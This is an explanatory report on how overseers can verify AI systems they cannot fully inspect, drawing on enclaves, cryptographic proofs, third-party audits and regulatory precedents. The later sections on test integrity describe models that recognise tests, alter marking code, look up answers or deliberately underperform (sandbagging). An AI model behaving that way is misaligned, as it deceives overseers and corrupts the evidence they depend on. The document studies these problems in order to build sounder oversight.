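The board could count this benefit only if the evaluators had examined the version the hospital uses, or one very similar, because a finding about an early training run or an internal model may not apply to the hospital's product. The board should also check whether the evaluators tested the property itself or only reviewed the supplier's own tests of it, as Transluce is doing at OpenAI.

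Suppose a foreign regulator, such as a British official, reads METR's November assessment to decide whether Anthropic's research is accelerating dangerously. The official can learn what a skilled evaluator concluded after seeing extensive private data, and which kinds of evidence the public version omits. But because most of the best evidence is redacted, the official cannot retrace the reasoning and has to treat the conclusion as expert testimony, whose value depends on METR's competence and independence.

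The regulator can ask for more than the public receives. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies share full audit reports with their boards and executives and, in some cases, with regulators. If Anthropic refused to send the full report abroad, the regulator could ask METR for a confidential briefing on the redacted items that matter most to its decision. Anthropic would have to agree to that too, and the American government might object.

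Readers should also find out whether the supplier could have blocked publication altogether. A blocked review may leave no public trace, so a series of favourable reviews could be only those the supplier allowed. One remedy is to announce each evaluation before it starts. Transluce published its terms on 13 November, several weeks before its staff were due to begin work, so if no report appears, outsiders will know that one was planned and can ask what happened.

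Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these programmes may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. The same is true of a customer's decisions. Before the next evaluation, the hospital and others in its purchasing bloc could ask the supplier to add a question to the agreed list, such as how often its internal tests found missing allergies. If the supplier refuses, the evaluators could publish the refusal. The border agency could propose a similar arrangement to the foreign state, in which a few of the agency's inspectors would spend a week in the other government's offices with a fixed list of questions about the risk scores and the right to publish which ones went unanswered.

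## Can a system be checked without being revealed?

Embedded evaluators see a supplier's secrets, so the supplier chooses them, supervises them and edits what they publish. A supplier has less to fear from an automated test that runs in isolation and releases only the result. The supplier must still cooperate, because somebody has to load the model, but it loses its best excuse for refusing, which is that inspection would expose its secrets.

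### Hiding the questions and the model

A tester who uses a supplier's ordinary service reveals the test questions to the supplier. The supplier may then train its next model on them, even by accident, and inflate that model's score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A tester could keep the questions secret by running the model on its own computers, but this requires the model's weights, which suppliers almost never share.

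A *secure enclave* lets both sides keep their secrets. It is an isolated part of a computer. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement identifying the exact software the enclave is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's published certificates. Engineers call this *remote attestation*.

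In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, either the supplier or the tester rents a computer with an enclave, and both check the signed statement for themselves. The supplier then sends the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the tester sends its questions and any code for marking the answers. The enclave runs nothing until both sides have approved all the code. It then runs the test, sends the results to whichever side they agreed on, and shuts down.

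Either side could use its code to smuggle out the other's secrets, but the code itself may be too secret to show. Each side can therefore black out parts of its code, while a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had tried a double-blind evaluation on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, ran the test using questions that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. They covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for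 first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 rehearsal in which Anthropic and the British institute used only public data and the old model GPT-2.

According to MINT Research, AVERI alone decrypted and marked the answers in its test, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score, so the public learned from the pilot that the method can work, but not how safe the model is.

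Trask and colleagues cite measurements by the chip maker NVIDIA showing that encrypting the memory slows the computer by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. Google does not publish the model's size, but the model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models need many linked chips, a setup the team has not yet tried.

An enclave protects its users unless the chip's manufacturer and the computer's owner collude. In this pilot, Google owned the model, the computer and the service that verified the attestation. AVERI also had to accept some code it could not inspect, because rewriting the model with open-source parts would have taken too much work. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, a problem British inspectors also had with Huawei's equipment. AVERI therefore depended partly on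 Google's honesty. Using another company's cloud and verification service would reduce that dependence.

The hospital could use the same method to test a model on real patient records without letting the supplier read them.

### From a signed score to a discharge letter

Suppose an auditor uses an enclave to test how often the hospital's model mentions a patient's allergy. The test does not show whether the supplier's customers receive the same model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to connect the test to the model customers receive.

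1. An enclave starts up with published software and creates an encryption key. It signs a statement that covers both. The supplier and the auditor check the statement, then use the key to send in the model and the test.
2. The enclave computes digital fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the test records, then runs the test. The model mentions the allergy in 4,990 of 5,000 letters. The enclave signs a certificate containing the fingerprints and the score, and publishes it in a public log.
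3. The supplier loads its model into a second enclave, which will serve the hospital. This enclave computes the fingerprint of the loaded weights and shuts down if it differs from the one in the log.
4. The hospital sends a patient's record. The second enclave returns a draft letter with a signature that covers the weights, the request, the draft and the score. The hospital's software checks the signature before a physician sees the draft.

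After the second step, the hospital knows only that a model with a certain fingerprint once scored 4,990 out of 5,000. The supplier could still serve the hospital a cheaper model. The last two steps link every letter to the tested model, whereas the weekly statistical comparison described earlier can miss a substitution that affects only some letters.

To expose a routing error like Claude's in 2025, the signature must cover the server's software and settings as well as the weights. If a records company such as Epic adds a confidential prompt to each record, the hospital cannot confirm the request's fingerprint because it has not seen the full request.

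Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They had to compress the model to fit, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original. An enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but the copy's score does not automatically apply to the original.

The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same type of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost. The larger multiple came from running the model without a graphics chip, which Amazon's enclaves could not use. At 1.84 tokens a second, the prototype would need about four and a half minutes to write a 500-token letter. Graphics chips with built-in enclaves, like the one in Google's pilot, avoid most of this delay.

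Everyone involved must trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to break into several makers' enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from different makers. An attacker would then have to break every enclave to forge all the results, but could steal the model by breaking only one.

### Proving a score with mathematics

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a supplier show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it needs no special chip. The supplier first publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. Software then turns the model's calculation into a large system of equations. For a given question and answer, the supplier can satisfy these equations only if the committed weights produce that answer. The supplier uses the weights to construct a short proof that they do, which anyone can check without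 seeing the weights.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove a test score this way. The supplier proves each of the model's answers, and a further proof can count the correct ones without revealing them. A customer can later demand proof that the same weights produced any past answer. The supplier delivers letters immediately and proves only those that the hospital challenges. If the supplier had used a different model for 1% of letters, 300 random challenges would expose the substitution 95% of the time.

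Unlike an enclave, this method reveals the questions to the supplier, which needs them to run the model. If the auditor withholds the questions until the supplier has committed to the model's weights, the supplier cannot train that model on them, though it could still train its next one on them.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for proving that a supplier trained its committed weights on a committed set of data. Such a proof could help an author find out whether the supplier used a particular book. The method hides the weights and the data but reveals the model's architecture. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that the committed weights predict a public text as well as the supplier says they do.

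Making a proof takes far longer than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, but only 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

Proofs of individual replies now work for much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a system called FlashProve on 2 November. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper about a competing system, reports that zkLLM handled models with up to 13 billion weights, whereas FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what a normal server needs to read the same text.

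FlashProve is not yet suitable for discharge letters. Anthropic demonstrated it on passages of 1,024 tokens, and many patient records are much longer. By default, each proof covers only one token of the reply. A reply that someone has cut short also passes as complete, so a letter could lose its final paragraph, including the patient's allergies, undetected.

Solberg's own system proves whole replies and handles passages of up to 16,384 tokens, on models with about 32 billion weights. A 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents to prove, or $12,800 a year for all the hospital's letters. But each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs, or five weeks of the hospital's letters, would reveal the weights completely. The system would therefore suit a hospital that rents an open-weight model, whose weights are already public, and wants to check that the hosting company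 is running the right one.

FlashProve and Sable produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Ordinary servers use rounded decimals, and their results can vary slightly with hardware and the number of simultaneous requests. FlashProve's version gave a different top choice for the next token than the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the supplier serves the ordinary version, the proof covers a slightly different model from the one in use. Song proposes checking random samples of the ordinary calculation instead, but with default settings, a supplier could skip almost half the work and still pass.

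A verifier does not have to trust the chip maker, but must trust the cryptography and the software. Anthropic's team had a computer check the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but only tested the programs that implement it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns that the assumptions behind such certificates can fail in practice.

### Is any of this ready to use?

Testing in an enclave is the closest to routine use, at least for models that fit on one chip. Its main advantage is making disclosure cheaper for the supplier. In the earlier example, inspection cost the supplier $1 million, of which $750,000 came from a 1% chance of a disastrous leak. If an enclave reduced that chance to 0.1%, the total would fall to $325,000, and the supplier would have difficulty citing the risk of theft as a reason to refuse. A purchasing bloc with a 30% chance of walking out would then need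 only 11 hospital groups, instead of 34, to make the supplier accept inspection.

The main doubts are about scale and independence. Nobody has yet run a double-blind test of a model that needs many chips, and the one company that has opened a commercial model to such tests also controlled much of the verification. Song objects that enclaves tie customers to particular chips, so a supplier using other hardware cannot take part. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that problem but take too much computation for everyday use. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reported FlashProve's release as "intermediate progress". For now, the hospital could reasonably ask for an enclave test before signing a contract and, later, for proofs of a few disputed letters.

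### A yes or no across a border

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a problem like the border agency's. To verify a disarmament treaty, they must confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but detailed measurements of its radiation would reveal how the warhead works. An *information barrier* is a sealed device that takes the measurements, compares them with agreed limits and shows only a green or red light. In a joint project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway built a prototype that checks for weapons-grade plutonium.

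The host country worries that such a device will record its secrets, and the inspectors worry that it will show green whatever the container holds. The two sides can reduce both risks by designing the device together and building several copies. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the measurement and take another apart.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the detectors never record the secret. The host first secretly loads each detector with a count, chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. The inspectors then send neutrons through the warhead to the detectors. A genuine warhead produces a uniform image because the totals match, while a fake produces a pattern.

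The foreign state refuses to score made-up travellers because the scores might reveal how its system works. A sealed computer, built jointly by the two states, might meet that objection. The foreign state would load its model, and the agency would load 1,000 pairs of invented travellers, each pair identical except for nationality. The computer would report only whether the average scores differed by more than five points, and a smuggler could not learn from that which ticket purchases look suspicious. But repeated questions could reveal more, since 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish between a million possibilities. The two states would therefore have to agree in advance on the questions and how many the agency may ask.

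The agency would also need to know that this model is the one that scores real travellers. It could choose 300 past travellers at random and have the sealed computer rescore them. If every new score matched the original, the agency could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its scores came from another system. The agency would need a digital fingerprint of each traveller's data from the day of the original score, to stop the foreign state from inventing data that fit the old scores.

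Governments might use similar tools to verify agreements on AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would let one state test another's model without revealing the model or the test questions. The devices could also prove that a developer ran certain tests regularly during training. Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Other proposals combine security features in AI chips with separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, so that a state would have to defeat several independent checks to cheat. Many of these devices do not exist yet, and engineers have not tested them against a determined government.

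Even perfect devices can check only the computers they are attached to. A state could train a forbidden model on hidden chips, so these proposals also rely on people. Hidden chips matter less to the border agency, because it needs to verify only the scores it receives.

### A faithful test can still be a bad one

These techniques provide evidence that a particular test ran on a particular model and produced the reported result (*integrity*). An overseer also needs to know that the test measures the harm that matters (*adequacy*). A chip or a proof can confirm that a calculation followed its instructions, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether the test would catch a dangerous discharge letter. Even a perfect score on MLCommons's questions about weapons and hate speech would not show whether the system leaves allergies out of such letters.

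A model can also get a misleading score on a relevant test. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how evaluators caught models looking up answers online and altering the code that marked their work. An enclave without internet access would prevent the lookups. But if the agreed test let the model alter the marking code, the enclave would sign the inflated score.

A signature also doesn't reveal whether a model is deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a little extra training on a single correct example consistently brought out the full ability of models that had been hiding it. The training sometimes improved ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove deception. An enclave could in principle run this training without exposing the weights, but only if the auditor had thought to include it in the test.

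The earlier example of a model that recognises tests shows how much integrity is worth. An unsafe model passed an ordinary test 5% of the time, and there was a 30% chance that it would recognise the test and behave well. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the supplier would secretly substitute a safe model for the test. The unsafe product then passes with probability

1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.468

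A safe product, which almost always passes, is therefore only about 2.1 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. An enclave that rules out the substitution raises this ratio to about 3. It would rise to 20 if the product also could not detect that it was being tested, but no signature can rule out such detection.

The hospital should therefore design the test before it pays for the signature. If it ran the 33,300-record test inside an enclave, a clean result would be tied to one set of weights. When the supplier changed those weights, the fingerprints would no longer match, and the board would have to decide whether to stop using the model until the hospital had tested it again.

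## When is it safe to rely on someone else's audit?

Even after marking 33,300 test drafts, the hospital would not know how well the supplier protects patient records or controls its updates. Every other customer has the same questions, so an auditor may already have answered them. Accountants have relied on each other's work for decades, and their rules show what to look for in another auditor's report.

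### What a service auditor's report covers

Suppose 500 companies use the same payroll firm, and each company's auditor needs to know whether the payroll figures are right. The firm hires one *service auditor*, who tests the firm's controls and writes a report for all 500 customers. A *control* is a routine safeguard, such as a rule that two people must approve every software change.

For services that affect customers' financial accounts, the international standard is IAASB's *ISAE 3402* (2022), and the American equivalent is a SOC 1 report. Customers who care about data security usually ask for a SOC 2 report. Moore Kingston Smith's *ISAE 3000 and ISAE 3402 explained* matches SOC 2 to a different international standard, ISAE 3000, so an ISAE 3402 report is probably the wrong one for the hospital. According to Secureframe, which sells compliance software, only licensed accounting firms can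 issue SOC 2 reports, which must cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy if the supplier chooses.

Processing integrity comes closest to the board's concern, because it covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. But the auditor tests the supplier's controls and doesn't check the discharge letters themselves. The auditor might confirm that a manager approved the test results for every new model, but not assess whether those tests would catch an allergy left out of a letter.

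Suppose the hospital's supplier sends it a SOC 2 report for the year to September 2026. The hospital should first check which type it is. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. PCAOB's *AS 2601*, an American standard for auditors who use such reports, describes the result as "reasonable, but not absolute, assurance" for the period specified. If the supplier changed its model in November, the report does not cover the change. Suppliers often cover such gaps with an unaudited letter stating that nothing important has changed.

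The hospital should then check that the report covers the discharge tool and not just, say, the supplier's consumer chatbot, and find out what the report leaves out. According to Ciferi, a website for auditors, a service auditor can either test a subcontractor's controls or "carve out" the subcontractor, naming it but not testing it. Most ISAE 3402 reports use carve-outs, also according to the site, because independent subcontractors rarely let the auditor in. If the hospital's supplier were a records company that rents its model, as Epic does in Groningen, the report might exclude both the model's developer and the cloud provider. The hospital would then need a separate report on each.

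The report's conclusions will probably also depend on the hospital running some controls of its own, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. The service auditor does not test these. If the hospital leaves old accounts open, a former employee may be able to get into patient records despite the supplier's controls. Ciferi warns that readers should question a report that lists no such controls, since most services depend on some.

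Finally, the hospital should read the auditor's tests and any exceptions they turned up. If the auditor picked 25 software changes at random and managers had approved all of them, the hospital could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of changes had skipped approval. That might be acceptable for minor changes, but not for new versions of the model.

Professional auditors sometimes skip these steps. A guide from the Center for Audit Quality (2017), which represents American audit firms, lists failures that PCAOB inspectors found in audits of brokers and dealers. Some auditors had obtained a service auditor's report without evaluating it, and some had not tested the customer's own controls.

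### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

An AI supplier may also offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The standard covers an organisation's *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to govern AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may leave some out if it justifies this in a *statement of applicability*.

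ISO writes the standard, but independent certification bodies issue the certificates, usually for three years with a check each year. A certificate is evidence that somebody at the supplier is responsible for AI risks and follows a procedure for handling them. This is useful because a company with no such procedure is unlikely to notice that an update has made its discharge letters worse.

The certificate does not cover how well any model works. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a supplier could hold a certificate while its model left a harmful omission in one of every 100 letters, as long as it had assessed and dealt with that risk under its own criteria. Customers usually see less than in a SOC 2 report, because the certification body's audit report stays with the supplier. The hospital should ask for the statement of applicability and check that the certificate's scope includes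 the discharge tool.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The supplier normally chooses and pays both its service auditor and its certification body. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the effect of this incentive.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The factories hired the auditors themselves. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for filing inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

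In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly moved half of the 473 factories subject to these audits in two industrial regions to the new system for two years. Each of these factories had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these *back-checks* showed them to be.

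Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely, which would bring the share down to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people.

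The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. An inspector can measure the same chimney again a few weeks later, but an AI auditor's judgement about whether a company manages its risks well is harder to repeat.

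### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Reliance can also fail because of how regulators use the auditor's work. Before 2008, American regulators used private agencies' ratings to set how much capital a bank needed to absorb losses. A bank had to hold $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary business loans and $4 for every $100 of most home mortgages, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage-backed securities with one of the two highest ratings.

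Because regulators' rules relied on credit ratings, a high rating saved a bank money even if the bank did not believe it. The companies that created mortgage securities chose and paid the rating agencies, and could switch to another agency if they disliked a rating. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove ratings from their rules.

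A health regulator would repeat this mistake if it exempted every supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from further checks. Suppliers would then want the cheapest certificate, and hospitals would have less reason to ask what it covered.

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX failed differently. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long authorised some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, partly because they knew the aircraft better than FAA engineers did. The MAX's new MCAS software could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and made it about four times as powerful, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

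An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial. Congressional investigators also obtained a 2016 survey of the staff doing the FAA's work, in which 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure.

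Banks had little reason to examine the mortgages, though they could have. The FAA wanted safe aircraft but no longer knew enough to notice what Boeing had left out. An AI regulator that relies on a supplier's own testers risks missing omissions in the same way. It needs some engineers of its own who can follow the testers' work, and a rule that the supplier must report every significant change directly to those engineers.

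### Identical security reports

SOC 2 reports had their own quality problem in 2026. Many accounting firms now use software platforms to collect a client's evidence and organise the audit. In May the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, alerted the people who review these firms' work that some firms might produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. An institute official said some firms were "leaning too heavily" on outside platforms.

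A copied report can look normal by itself, so the institute told reviewers that one file is often not enough. It suggested comparing about five, along with the previous year's reports, where there are signs of elevated risk. Reviewers should also check whether the auditor had a realistic amount of time. The hospital's purchasing bloc could make the same checks on the reports its members receive from different suppliers, especially if one accounting firm wrote several of them.

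Anonymous allegations against one platform, Delve, had already drawn attention to the problem. In March, DeepDelver (2026), who claims to be a former client, accused the start-up in *Delve* of faking evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms simply approved. The founders denied fraud and called the posts a smear campaign, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), which also reports that some of Delve's clients handle American patients' health data. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the company's reply that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. Nobody has proved the allegations. The institute's warning is stronger evidence of a wider problem because it came from its own monitoring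 of audit firms.

### Illinois's audit law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The bill, SB 315, had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York do not require them.

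The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028 if they have annual revenue above $500 million and their models exceed a certain amount of training computation. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act still leaves developers with much of the influence over auditors that the Gujarat experiment removed.

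| Feature | Gujarat experiment | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | The developer chooses |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central pool | The developer pays, but cannot make payment depend on the result |
| Checks on the auditor | An independent agency repeats 20% of readings | None required |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | None |

An Illinois developer cannot refuse to pay for a critical report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. The Act also does not limit how many years an auditor may serve the same developer.

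The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly entitle the auditor to test the model or examine its weights, and a developer could argue that a compliance audit requires neither.

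The auditor mainly checks whether the developer obeys the Act, which requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it, and also assesses the developer's internal controls. Because the developer writes the framework, it could earn a favourable report by following weak rules. The framework concerns catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping human control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It does not cover errors such as missing allergies.

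The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer can redact their copy on the same grounds. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests officials may sometimes obtain one, but the Act gives them no clear right to it.

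A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the fine, but a hospital could still use the published report to learn which documents the auditor read and where the developer departed from its own rules.

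### Relying on a government's secret review

A government's testers do not depend on the supplier for their income, and may have access to classified intelligence that no private auditor can see. A regulator in another country might therefore prefer to rely on the American government's reviews of advanced models, but it cannot read the rules for those reviews.

In August 2026 the White House agreed a voluntary framework with leading AI companies and decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the White House briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models appear to be excluded.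 President Trump's June order had allowed the government to classify the tests used to decide which models are covered.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked the president in September to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts. For example, the exact test questions may need to stay secret. Publishing the list of dangers tested and what happens after a bad result would reveal much less than publishing the questions.

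Without that information, a foreign regulator can learn very little from a model's release. The developer may not have submitted the model for review, or American officials may have found a problem and allowed the release anyway. Even a thorough national security review might not cover the harms the regulator cares about, and the officials could judge a risk to another country acceptable.

The testers' independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A foreign regulator would want to know whether the White House could change a test result, although the report does not show that anyone has done so.

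Governments rely on each other's inspections when they can check them. The United States and the EU accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, which lets both spend more time on factories elsewhere. Before accepting European inspections, the US Food and Drug Administration assessed the inspectorate of each EU member country, finishing in 2019. Both sides kept the right to inspect factories themselves.

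Aviation regulators also rely on each other, and most had accepted the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX after a more limited review of their own. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did. The EU's regulator made its own assessment before letting the MAX fly again, which it could do because it had kept engineers capable of the work. A country that relied entirely on American AI testing would not have the staff to make its own assessment of an AI system.

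The foreign regulator could ask US officials for a confidential briefing on which version of the model they tested, which dangers they tested for, and what they found. If it receives no answer, it should treat the American review as no evidence either way and limit the model's use as if nobody had tested it.

### When to rely and when to test

Customers who each insist on their own audit can waste a lot of work. If 100 hospital groups each marked 33,300 drafts at ten minutes a draft, their clinicians would spend 555,000 hours. If all the groups used the same version of the tool on similar patients, one shared test taking 5,550 hours could replace the separate ones. Few hospitals employ anyone who could interpret a model's activations, so a hospital that sent its own team might also learn less than it could from reading METR's reviews. The banks' pooled audits of cloud providers show that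 customers can share the work without leaving it to the supplier.

Sharing also means that one auditor's mistake can affect every customer at once, as happened with credit ratings. An overseer can reasonably rely on another party's audit if it meets these conditions:

1. The audit covered the claim the overseer needs to make, for the version now in use.
2. The auditor had the access and skill to find a serious fault.
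3. The auditor could report that fault without losing future work, or someone independent repeats part of the audit.
4. The overseer can read the findings, exceptions and exclusions, or can question someone who has.
5. The overseer keeps enough expertise to notice a mistake, and still tests whatever depends on its own circumstances.

By these standards, a careful SOC 2 report could satisfy the hospital's board about who can read patient records, but not about omissions. The city would still need its survey of residents, whatever the published audit of its platform concluded. The border agency might accept the work of the foreign state's inspectors if it could question them about how they tested the scores, though the inspectors would still work for the government whose system they inspect.

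The hospital's bloc could also copy the Gujarat system for its shared test of omissions. Members would pay a fixed fee into a pool, the supplier would vet a list of auditors for security, and the bloc would pick one by lot. A second team would then re-mark a random fifth of the drafts, about 6,660, which would take 1,110 hours. Picking by lot would help less if the list were short, because each auditor might hope to win other work from the same supplier. In that case, the bloc would have to depend more on the second team, and should staff it with clinicians who do no work for AI companies.

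## How does oversight become empty, and how can one tell?

An overseer can commission audits, read every report and still learn nothing about whether a system is safe. This seldom requires dishonesty. A temporary exception may become permanent, or paperwork may replace evidence about harm. Each reviewer may rely on an earlier review, and the first review on the supplier's own statement. The rules may also leave out the system that is hardest to check.

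### An exception that became permanent

The US government's FedRAMP programme reviews the security of cloud services so that each agency does not have to. Agencies could use a product during its review, which is a reasonable exception if the review is short. The review of GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data, lasted almost five years.

The Justice Department adopted GCC High early in 2020, and FedRAMP began its review that April. According to ProPublica, the reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers, but never received them in the detail they wanted. In October 2023, after 480 hours of work, FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. A new team took over in 2024 and examined two of the many services in the package. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall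 security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024, largely because a refusal would have affected the agencies already using it.

Microsoft blames the delay on FedRAMP, which it says had no standard for the diagrams. Microsoft also maintains that GCC High passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". The reviewers could not tell whether it was secure.

The same thing could happen at the hospital if the board approves the model for six months while it waits for the supplier's internal test results. Refusing the model on the first day would cause little disruption, but switching it off six months later would require about 27 extra physician hours a day. The supplier knows this, so it would have less reason to send the results than it had at the start.

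### Reports in place of results

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Millions of these advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU. The Commission believes that the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports, and that Meta never properly assessed how likely or severe it was. A regulator that only checked whether Meta had filed the reports would have found no problem. Meta can still contest the Commission's preliminary finding.

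A hospital can make the same mistake. Its board might receive a quarterly report showing that 98% of physicians have completed AI training, the AI committee has met three times and every vendor form is complete. None of these figures would change if the number of harmful omissions doubled.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why auditors come to rely on such figures. Auditors cannot examine all of an organisation's work, so they examine its system for controlling that work. The organisation then produces the records that auditors look for, which reassures everyone whether or not the work has improved. Power called audits of this kind "rituals of verification".

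The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied why authorities accept such records. US civil rights laws banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what employers had to do. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies and complaint offices, some effective and others mostly for show. Judges gradually came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped define what the law required of them.

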